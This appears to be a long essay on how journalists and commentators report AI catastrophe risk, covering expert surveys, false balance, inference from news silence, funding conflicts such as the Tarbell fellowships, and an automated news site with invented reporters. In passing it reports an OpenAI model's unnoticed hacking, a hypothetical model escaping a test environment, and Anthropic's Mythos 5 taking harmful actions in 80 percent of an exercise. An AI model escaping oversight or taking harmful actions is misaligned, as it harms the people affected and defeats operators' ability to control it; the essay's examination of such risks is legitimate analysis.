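Read very literally, the sentence may be true. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered a few weeks later, gave a 1 percent chance by 2030 of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, even if AI progresses rapidly. So the median expert did not expect imminent extinction. The phrase "academia and industry" also leaves out safety researchers at nonprofits, and in Field's survey the academic and industry groups leaned slightly towards thinking that people overstate the risks. Someone can also put the risk at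 5 percent and still agree that the number has no scientific support, because it is a guess.

But none of these surveys asked experts whether the claims have scientific support, so they can't show that "most" would say no. Many readers will also pass over the word "imminent" and conclude that experts dismiss the danger, when a majority of the researchers who answered in 2023 put the chance of something like extinction at 5 percent or more. The story adds that these experts think the forecasts overestimate existing technology, but in Field's survey only 43 percent agreed with the broader statement that catastrophic risks are overstated.

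Five months later, Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His statement doesn't refute the Post's claim about most experts, and the Post could not have known of it in April. But it would be a good reason to recheck the claim before repeating it in September. A safer version would have been: "In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, with no date attached. Few experts have predicted that it will happen soon." The reporter would have needed to check the second sentence too.

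### The argument over *The AI Doc*

In her Techdirt review of *The AI Doc*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses the film of false balance, arguing that the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side. Her main example is the film's placement of Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She also objects that the worst predictions come first, that the director rarely challenges his guests, and that the film leaves out their more extreme proposals, such as Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

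Others think the public hears too little about the danger. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, told the Post there was a "massive awareness gap". *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that the probabilities knowledgeable experts give warrant serious attention "rather than dismissal as science fiction". If there were a broad consensus that AI threatens catastrophe, as the treaty proposal asserts, giving sceptics half of a film's time would create false balance in their favour.

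Both sides' arguments depend on expert opinion being lopsided, and the surveys don't show that it is. Weiss-Blatt's argument is weak where it relies on credentials. She contrasts a distinguished scientist with a man who has no academic standing, but one could as easily contrast Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who in 2023 gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, one of the film's enthusiasts. A viewer couldn't learn from either pairing what researchers in general believe.

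She has a better case against giving prominence to near-certain predictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95 percent. In the 2023 survey, only about one in ten researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25 percent chance. A film that opens with several people who expect extinction may leave viewers thinking that worried experts usually expect it, when most of them consider it a possibility. The complaint about unchallenged guests is also fair, regardless of what the surveys show.

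A producer who looks for one optimist and one pessimist may also overlook researchers who are both hopeful and worried. Of the researchers surveyed in 2023 who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

### One survey on television, three ways

Suppose a television programme has two minutes for the first question in the 2023 survey, which 1,321 researchers answered.

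The producer could invite one researcher who answered 90 percent and another who answered 0. A viewer who trusts both equally may settle on the midpoint, 45 percent, which is nine times the median. Another viewer may decide that the field has split into two camps, or that nobody knows anything. The experiments on climate coverage suggest that the two guests would influence viewers even if the presenter also read out the survey's results.

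Alternatively, the presenter could give only the median and say that the typical AI researcher puts the chance at 5 percent. This is accurate and quick, but it suggests that researchers cluster around 5 percent, and a viewer could take it as a scientific measurement, like a 5 percent chance of rain.

To report the spread, the presenter can use the interquartile range of 19 points that Grace and colleagues give. This is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the ranked list and the answer three-quarters of the way up. The lower answer must be between 0 and the median of 5, so the upper one must be between 19 and 24. The presenter can then say, "In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered this question put the chance at 5 percent or less, but a quarter put it at about 20 percent or more. Most of those invited didn't answer, and these are personal judgments."

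| Format | What the viewer hears | What the viewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One guest from each side | 90% and 0% | The risk is about even, or experts know nothing |
| Median | 5% | Experts broadly agree on a small risk |
| Spread | Half at 5% or less, a quarter at about 20% or more | Experts disagree widely, and many see a serious risk without expecting disaster |

Only the third viewer has a fair idea of what the researchers said. She still doesn't know whether they were right, and she hasn't heard their reasons, which Gerken's principles would also require the programme to give. If there is time for guests after that, the producer could invite one researcher who puts the risk near 5 percent and another who puts it near 20 percent, and ask each what evidence would change their estimate.

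## Dismissing a warning or leaving it out

A producer with two minutes to cover an AI survey could also drop the item or invite a columnist to tell viewers that the whole subject is nonsense. Many journalists feel that a warning needs evidence and a dismissal doesn't, because the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the extraordinary claim.

A columnist who dismisses a warning by writing "Nobody has given a good reason to believe this" is judging the arguments made so far. To do that fairly, the columnist has to have read them but doesn't need to know anything about the future. "This will never happen" is a forecast, and it needs the same kind of support as "this will happen". Columnists can easily start by finding the arguments weak and end by promising readers that they are safe. People who raise the alarm can make the same mistake, going from "nobody has shown that this is safe" to "this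 will kill us".

Failed predictions of human extinction support the sceptic less than they may seem to. Every prediction whose date has passed was wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be here to say so. Smaller disasters are a better guide because people survive them and write about them, and their history includes ignored warnings as well as false alarms.

Editors need less evidence to leave a warning out than to dismiss it, because they receive far more warnings than they can print and can't refute them all. But readers also draw conclusions from what they don't see in the news.

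### "I would have heard about it by now"

Coverage reliance means inferring that something is false because you would have heard about it in the news if it were true. Goldberg titled a 2011 book chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In an opinion piece for the Illinois Times, he recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen significantly around the world over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard, but the news had paid the change little attention. The same reasoning works very well for the Eiffel Tower, which is almost certainly standing if you haven't heard that it collapsed.

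In his book *Relying on Others* (2010), Goldberg gives five conditions that together are enough for such a belief to count as knowledge, if it is true. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, quotes them. In plainer words, they are:

1. Some people in the community tend to report on the subject.
2. They reliably discover the truth about it and publish what they find.
3. They have had enough time to do so.
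4. The person has not come across a report.
5. The person would have come across one if it existed.

All five hold for someone who concludes that no AI system has yet killed a million people because the news hasn't reported it. A lack of news coverage is a much less reliable guide to what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic had missed the January 2026 incident in its own records, so reporters could hardly have published it, and readers couldn't infer from the lack of coverage that it hadn't happened.

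The inference from silence is weakest for the danger itself. In the newspaper piece, Goldberg says that anyone who relies on silence assumes, among other things, that the relevant facts are easy to observe. Unlike a collapsed tower, a 5 percent chance of losing control of AI is hard to observe, and no particular day's events would make it news.

How much a reader should infer from the press's silence about an event depends on how likely the press was to report it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an AI model escaped from a test environment last month. If the press would report 90 percent of such escapes, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 2 percent. If it would report only 10 percent, her estimate should fall only to about 18 percent. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, defend the unpopular slogan that absence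 of evidence is evidence of absence, if the source is good enough. They doubt that Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, was entitled to reply with the opposite slogan when critics pointed out that nobody had found evidence of banned weapons in Iraq.

Journalists also judge warnings by whether others have covered them. An editor may ignore a warning because no rival has reported it, but the rivals may be ignoring it for the same reason, in which case nobody has looked into it. Each newspaper that leaves the warning out gives readers more reason to think there is nothing to report.

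As Palermos understands Goldberg's account, whether such a belief is justified depends on how well the person's expectations match what the press covers. Few readers could judge that for AI without a count of what the news contains.

### What the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that reported actual or possible harms and sorted the harms into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

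| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as loss of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images of children | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

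Existential risks appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of everything the researchers collected. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

The percentages are rough. The researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand and compared GPT-4o's answers with their own. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they judged about 15 percent of its choices to be plainly wrong. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they wanted, which had disappeared or were behind paywalls.

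*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, sorts 12,385 articles from six countries into different categories, and does so more accurately. A fifth of the American articles dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. In those articles, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose guardrails are easy to break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction. So two Americans could both read plenty about AI safety and have quite different dangers in mind. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla call the general problem "partisan coverage filtering", a term Goldberg mentions. The six-country study can't independently confirm the figures from the 27 countries, since both draw on the same news database for the same months.

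A share of 7 percent isn't obviously too small, since lost jobs and faked videos affect many people now and editors have good reason to write about them. But before late 2024, readers who had seen little about extinction could not safely conclude that researchers were unconcerned, because many who answered the 2023 survey were worried.

### "It's marketing"

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the best version of the argument that warnings of AI catastrophe are marketing. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and people who believe a technology could wipe out civilisation are likely to believe it can also answer their email. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. But he also writes that the risks can be real, so his argument doesn't support a columnist who concludes that they aren't.

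Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, sees more deliberate calculation. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe. He argues that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies divert attention to future harms. His evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits, and discussing proven problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules.

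The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people were reacting to a more capable model. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in the same month as the call for a moratorium, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio signed the call too. The companies also didn't invent the idea of AI catastrophe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, years before there was a chatbot to sell. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely saw how well the story worked than planned it together in secret. An internal memo, or figures showing that frightened customers buy more, would be much better evidence of a strategy than the timing.

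Suppose a commentator is right about a company's motive for warning of catastrophe. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives its audience no information about the danger. Someone who put the risk at 5 percent before hearing it should still put it at 5 percent afterward. To lower her estimate, she would need some reason to think that companies warn more when there is less to fear. A motive is a reason to look for other evidence instead of taking the company's word, and the same is true when a company calls its product safe.

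### "It's a distraction"

Natasha Lennard's headline in The Intercept called technology executives' warnings a distraction from the harm that AI already does. Ball reports a similar view from Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen, intentionally or not. Ball lists fraud and faked political videos among the dangers that urgently need laws. The claim that warnings distract people from existing harms is about how people respond to warnings, so researchers can test it.

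*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried more about present harms than about existential ones.

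Hoes does not seem to have hoped for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes her for calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings, but concedes that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result.

The experiments measured people's worry, which has no fixed limit, but a news bulletin has limited time. If a programme spends its only AI item on extinction, it has no time left for fraud. Kayser-Bril's complaint is about legislators, who also have limited time. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The 27-country count is also somewhat reassuring, because existential risks took up far too little of the news before November 2024 to have displaced much else. It can't show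 what happened to other AI stories in September 2026.

If a critic could show that a news bulletin dropped a story about fraud to make room for one about extinction from AI, the critic would have a good complaint against the editor. That complaint would not be evidence about the risk of extinction, which may be real even if the editor chose badly.

### "They have been wrong before"

A speaker's poor record is a better reason for doubt than a motive, because it bears directly on how often the speaker is right. Ball's column calls most of the AI industry's predictions wrong, and its subheading adds that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators. Testing that second claim would require comparing insiders' dated predictions with outsiders' predictions on the same questions.

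It would also matter which way the insiders were wrong. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, which Ball says astonishes people who develop drugs. If insiders regularly exaggerate what AI will do, we should discount their fears along with their hopes. But the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would take longer to do publishable mathematics than it did. Someone who has repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress also has a poor record, but that record is no reason to feel safer.

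Serazio points out that the alarm of 2023 sounded much like the alarm of 2026. The lack of a catastrophe in between is weak evidence that the earlier warning was false, though readers may conclude that it was. Even someone who spread a 10 percent risk equally over ten years would give a 96 percent chance of getting through the first three and a half years unharmed.

Ball is more persuasive when he discusses the reasons people give. He complains that nobody seems curious about how Evan Hubinger arrived at a 10 percent chance of extinction. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could kill everyone, Ball reports, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. Ball would have then asked whether Coxon had anything else to support his claim. Any interviewer could have asked this, and a weak answer would have helped viewers judge the argument as well as Coxon.

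Ball writes that the OpenAI model was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". They weren't, so his own reassurance also needs a follow-up question about how often operators do pay attention.

### Evidence that has gone out of date

Even a well-supported dismissal may soon be out of date. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar environments. People could solve all of them, but the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. A columnist writing that spring could have cited these results as excellent evidence that AI still couldn't handle problems ordinary people find manageable.

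By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, according to the ARC Prize statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, and a careful report would give both figures. Either score makes the spring column wrong about the autumn's models, and a columnist who reused the old figure in December should have known better.

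The new scores remove one reason for thinking AI can't cause a catastrophe, though they don't show that it will. They seriously weaken the columnist's argument if it was really that AI can't reason, but hardly affect it if it was that governments would step in before AI became dangerous.

Alarming evidence also goes out of date. A writer would make the columnist's mistake by using the 80 percent rate of harmful actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 to describe the company's newer models, which did much better in the same exercise. The simplest precaution is to give the date of a result and look for a newer one before publishing.

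### False alarms and missed warnings

People who want journalists to take warnings of catastrophe seriously often argue that ignoring a true warning would do far more harm than passing on a false one. Suppose that passing on a false warning does 1 unit of harm, through needless fear or abandoned useful projects, and that ignoring a true one does 50. If the chance that the warning is true is p, ignoring it does 50p units of harm on average, and passing it on does 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1/51, so on these figures an editor should pass on any warning with more than about a 2 percent chance of being true.

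This assumes that publishing a true warning always prevents the harm, which is far too optimistic. If publishing prevents the harm only some of the time, a warning has to be more likely to be true to be worth publishing.

| How often publishing a true warning prevents the harm | Chance of being true at which it is worth passing on |
|---|---|
| Always | 2% |
| One time in ten | 17% |
| One time in twenty | 29% |

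Each false alarm may also make the audience less likely to act on the next warning, which would move the editor down the table.

The figures of 1 and 50 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If extinction is a million times worse than a false alarm, and publishing always prevents it, an editor should publish any warning with more than a one in a million chance of being true. That would include almost any stranger's frightening theory. The calculation also leaves out most of an editor's options, such as spending a day checking the warning or publishing it with an account of its weaknesses.

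A warning also doesn't become more likely to be true because ignoring it would be terrible. The possible harm is a reason to look into the warning, and it is why a dismissal needs as much evidence as an alarm. A columnist who tells people they can safely ignore a danger should have evidence in proportion to the harm that would follow if they took that advice and it was wrong. If the danger might kill everyone, the columnist needs a great deal of evidence. A columnist who doesn't have it can still say that the case for the danger is weak.

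The coronavirus is the precedent people most often have in mind. In January and February 2020, some American news outlets told readers to worry about flu instead. Flu was killing far more Americans at the time, but the new virus was spreading so quickly that the comparison was out of date within weeks. Goldberg writes in the Illinois Times that people were mistaken if they assumed, early in the pandemic, that their newspapers were fully informing them of the known health risks. An editor could easily have avoided most of this by printing that the virus was spreading fast and that nobody knew how far it would go.

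The precedent is limited because doctors had seen epidemics before and could count the cases in this one. People who cite it should also remember 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

### Holding back what people might misread

Some journalists leave things out because they expect the audience to misunderstand. An editor might cut a warning to avoid panic, or cut the doubts about a warning so that people will act on it. The philosopher Stephen John has argued that scientific institutions may sometimes do something like this. Carrie Figdor, a philosopher and former news journalist, sets out his argument and replies to it in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023).

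John says that many people misunderstand how science works. They may think, for instance, that stubbornness is always a fault in a scientist, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until someone can gather enough evidence for it. When they see how scientists work, or hear them admit uncertainty, they may stop trusting sound conclusions. John accepts that honesty should be the default, but he thinks an institution should aim to be effective, which means getting people to accept what it is in their interest to believe. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep and shouts that there is a pack. The townspeople correctly believe that the sheep are in danger and come to help.

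Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign, communications and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action on AI. They report that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A campaigner can reasonably choose the message that works, but if a reporter left out warnings of extinction for the same reason, readers would mistake her selection for a fair account of what is known.

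Figdor objects that the shepherd treats the townspeople's beliefs as tools. John himself condemns "wishful speaking", or passing on poorly established claims for some practical purpose, as disrespectful to the audience. Figdor sees the same disrespect in a useful exaggeration. She accepts choosing a framing that people will understand, as long as the story expresses the same degree of certainty as its sources.

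Figdor also doubts that openness makes trust fragile. Scientists and journalists now compete with many other sources, and people decide whom to believe partly by who treats them with respect. The New York Times, for example, has begun to explain beside some stories how its reporters verified them. Figdor admits that this may not persuade everyone.

She also argues, less convincingly, that an account of journalism's norms must be inadequate if it doesn't fit how journalists reliably behave. But journalists can reliably behave badly, as the coverage of death panels showed, so what they usually do doesn't show what they ought to do. The objection about disrespect doesn't depend on how journalists behave.

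John's argument has a further problem when applied to AI. His shepherd can see the wolf, so he knows that exaggerating will lead people to a true belief. A reporter who exaggerates the danger of AI to make people act, or plays it down to keep them calm, doesn't know which belief is true.

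## Funding, sponsorship and disclosure

A reporter can give readers a misleading picture of AI without exaggerating or hiding anything if somebody pays her to cover only one kind of story. Suppose half of all safety tests on AI models end badly, and a funder pays her to write only about those. A reader who sees ten accurate stories in a row about bad results, and thinks the reporter chose the tests at random, will conclude that most tests end badly, because if only half did, the chance of ten in a row would be about one in a thousand. A reader who knew what the funder was paying for would conclude only that at least ten tests had ended badly. Funding can therefore affect which true claims reach an audience, and people can't allow for it unless they know about it.

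A conflict of interest is a circumstance, such as a salary or a grant, that gives someone a reason to favour one conclusion. Reporters can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not they have one. Critics on both sides of the AI debate often prove that someone was paid and leave their audience to assume that the stories were false.

### The Tarbell dispute

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and The Guardian. It has offered up to $50,000 for a nine-month placement. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.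 The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, gave Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million.

In autumn 2025, NBC News published a Tarbell fellow's story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits critical of it. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, Semafor, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the writer, not about the reporting. NBC then added a disclosure to the story.

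OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the institute's gift to Tarbell. It matters when one party to a dispute has given money to the organisation that pays the reporter. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates the gift to 2024, so NBC could have found the connection by asking Tarbell before publishing. But the complaint gave no reason to doubt that OpenAI had made the threats. Legal threats are usually made in letters, and the contents of a letter don't depend on who pays the reporter.

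The disclosure named only the Future of Life Institute, according to Tani and the Examiner. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. This connection may matter as much as the disclosed one, because a story that damages OpenAI could help a company that Tarbell's main donor has backed. However, Tani notes that fellows have also written critically about Anthropic.

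Tarbell says that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. This should keep donors out of individual stories, but donors still chose to fund reporting on AI rather than another subject, and Tarbell still selects the fellows. According to the Examiner, the center says on its website that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". Yet its funding appeal on Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists journalists' scepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years among the problems with AI coverage. Tarbell might therefore mistake a sceptical applicant for an uninformed one.

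The Examiner reviewed what the 2025 fellows published and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But its list also includes deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which reporters without Tarbell funding cover too. The Examiner names no false story, and to show that the donors had changed the news, it would have needed to compare the fellows' work with that of other AI reporters at the same outlets.

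The Examiner's stronger point is that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom cutting jobs will find it easiest to keep the reporter it doesn't pay, and over several years this could change what it covers, even if no donor ever contacts an editor.

### Paid video makers

Groups that worry about AI also pay video creators. The Inquirer reports that by April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through its digital media accelerator, and that the application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, pays established channels to carry its message. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of the popular science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million.

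A sponsor pays to reach these viewers, who came for a presenter they already trusted. Most of them would probably never have looked for a campaign group's video. Tani observes that podcasts can charge more for advertisements the host reads aloud, for the same reason.

The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required fellows to devote 60 percent of their content during those weeks to the effects of AI on society, which could mean job losses as well as catastrophe. The rule did not dictate their conclusions, but a follower who saw a favourite creator switch from discussing novels to discussing AI might well attribute the change to worry rather than to the fellowship.

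Presenters who accept sponsorship don't always share the sponsor's opinion. Hank Green, the *SciShow* presenter, said that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", and pointed to his unsponsored interviews with people who hold a range of views. Someone who watched only the sponsored episode would not have learned this unless Green mentioned it there.

### AI company money in journalism

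AI companies fund journalism as well, and OpenAI is the most active. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* and the company's own announcement, OpenAI (2026), give these terms:

| Recipient | Year | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local news | 2023 | $5 million, and $5 million in credits for OpenAI's technology |
| Lenfest Institute for Journalism | 2024 | Grants, engineering help and credits for large city newspapers |
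| Axios | 2025 | Money to expand into several cities, and AI tools, in a deal that includes access to part of Axios' archive |
| American Journalism Project | 2026 | $5 million, and $3 million in credits, over two years |
| Journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern | 2026 | More than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions |

OpenAI helped launch a journalism ethics programme at New York University in 2023. An OpenAI executive told Axios that the company sees its local news deals as part of its mission, not as a commercial necessity. But the company has commercial reasons to want good relations with publishers, since The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing it over copyright.

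Money from an AI company creates a different risk from a Tarbell grant. Tarbell pays for someone to write about AI, so its grants directly affect the amount of AI coverage. OpenAI's grants mostly pay for software, training and expansion, which don't require anyone to write about AI. But a publisher that has hired staff in a new city with OpenAI's help has something to lose if the deal ends, and its editors know this when they decide how hard to pursue a story about the company. Neither Axios nor OpenAI describes any condition on coverage, and Axios says it has editorial independence.

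One article can involve both kinds of money. The Washington Post's story about paid video makers, which the Inquirer republished, disclosed that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. The Inquirer is one of the newspapers in the Lenfest programme that OpenAI supports, but the republished story doesn't mention that. The omission is hardly sinister, since an editor who republishes another newspaper's story may not think to add their own newspaper's connections.

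### Content with hidden backers

Some political money is harder to trace than the funding in the cases so far, which a determined reader could identify. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums), has gathered more than $140 million in contributions and commitments from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. According to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*, the PAC funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, which ran a campaign with lifestyle influencers. The influencers' followers would see what looked like a personal opinion without being able to see who had paid for it.

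In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the email gave the title of an article that supposedly hadn't been written yet and offered only a written interview with loaded questions. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that no such reporter existed.

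According to Tom's Hardware, the site had published 94 articles since late December through an automated system. A detection program classified 97 percent of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, but Johnston also found signs of automation in the site's public code. Some of the articles attacked critics of the AI industry.

Johnston has much stronger evidence about how the site worked than about who paid for it. He wrote in his headline that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it", and he reports links to Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm. Futurism called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and had received no reply from OpenAI when it published. Johnston also has an interest, because he works for a group that campaigns against the conduct of AI companies. A careful reporter repeating his claim could say no more than that the super PAC "appears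 to be" funding the site.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising. Under its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, an endorser should disclose a connection to a product's seller, such as payment, if the audience would not expect the connection and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The disclosure has to be hard to miss and easy to understand, so a line that viewers see only if they open the full description under a video would not be enough.

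The FTC's endorsement guides are about products and services, so they clearly cover a creator whom an AI company pays to praise its chatbot. They fit much less well when ControlAI pays for a warning about extinction or Build American AI pays for a post against regulation, because neither group is selling anything and the FTC has only limited authority over nonprofits. Viewers may therefore have less protection when a sponsor wants their political support than when it wants to sell them a product.

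Journalists' own codes cover opinions as well as products. The Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest, disclose those they can't avoid, and label sponsored content prominently. Many nonprofit newsrooms follow the Institute for Nonprofit News standard, quoted on Proof News' *Donors*, which requires a newsroom to keep full authority over its content and maintain a firewall between its coverage and all its sources of revenue. The Examination's *Policies* adopts the same standard and promises openness about every aspect of its funding. Poynter, a journalism institute, discloses contributions of $50,000 or more. A $50,000 threshold would cover the Future of Life Institute's gift to Tarbell, but it could miss the payment for a single sponsored video.

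The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* calls for editorial independence "both real and perceived". An entirely independent newsroom may still look bought, as NBC did to OpenAI, while another may seem independent because nobody has noticed who funds it.

### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure helps most when people see it as they read the story. Transformer, a publication about AI that Tarbell runs, says on its *Editorial standards and ethics* page that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. A regular subscriber can take that into account, but someone who opens one article from a friend's link probably won't. The people who read NBC's story before OpenAI complained had no disclosure at all.

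Even a prominent disclosure shows readers only that someone had a reason to be selective, not what they left out. A reader of ten stories about failed safety tests needs to know how many other tests there were and how they ended, and she can't work that out from a line about the funder. People also find it hard to correct for selection even when they know about it. Koehler's participants knew he had picked the most extreme film reviews, but the excerpts still influenced them.

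Editors can do more than disclose funding. NBC could have given a story involving the Future of Life Institute to a reporter whose salary came from NBC, and let its fellow cover something else. A creator with a sponsor could say in the video what the sponsor wants, as well as its name. For a viewer who has never heard of ControlAI, "ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, paid for this" is much more useful than "ControlAI paid for this", and takes only a second longer to say.

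### Should people discount all funded work?

Tani suggests that because few people trust the media, editors should think twice before taking in reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view. That is reasonable advice about appearances. Some critics go further and treat the payment as a reason to disregard the work, regardless of its content.

If applied evenly, this rule would leave readers with very little. It would exclude the Tarbell fellow's story on OpenAI, the Post's story on paid video makers, Axios' reporting on AI and Johnston's investigation of the Acutus site, since each came from someone with a financial tie to one side or the other. When Tani asked a leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media about Tarbell, that person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved. The discussion of false balance cited Gina Chua's warning against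 building a story around a striking quotation. Chua runs the centre at the City University of New York that is working with OpenAI, and thanked the company in its announcement. That connection doesn't weaken her warning, because anyone can judge the reasons for it.

A better rule is to discount a funded story in proportion to how much of it readers must take on trust. They can give full weight to a letter the reporter reproduces or a test result they can look up. They should be warier of a phrase such as "experts increasingly fear" or "critics have offered no evidence", because the writer chose which experts to call and which evidence to count. The Acutus articles deserve almost no trust on anything readers can't check. They would deserve little even if their funding raised no concerns, because no named person answers for their mistakes.

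Readers can also look at what an outlet publishes against its funder's interest. Axios had funding from OpenAI when it interviewed Coxon about his resignation and reported that insiders feared AI could kill everyone. Such stories are some evidence that the funding hasn't silenced the outlet, but they can't rule out a subtler effect, because readers never see the stories an editor decided not to pursue.

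## Commentators with no institutional role

Many of the people who tell the public about AI catastrophe have no editor and have never worked in a newsroom. They write newsletters, make videos or post to their followers, and it isn't obvious that journalists' duties apply to them. A sceptic could argue that they don't:

1. A duty to check a claim before publishing it comes from holding a role, such as that of a reporter.
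2. An independent writer holds no such role.
3. Without a role, people owe one another only honesty and sensible reasoning from whatever evidence they happen to have.

On this argument, an independent writer who sincerely repeats a falsehood about AI has done nothing wrong by failing to check it. Goldberg's account of what people should have known seems to support the sceptic, because much of what a person should have known, on that account, depends on their role.

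### One false sentence and five speakers

In the 2023 survey that people usually cite on AI risk, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. It is therefore false to say the survey found that most AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity, and anyone could discover this in about ten minutes by opening the paper.

Suppose five people publish the sentence: a news reporter, a newspaper columnist, an independent newsletter writer with 200,000 readers, a video maker paid by a campaign group, and a man with 150 followers, most of them friends. All five believe it, and none has opened the survey. The example would work equally well with the opposite falsehood, that researchers see no danger at all.

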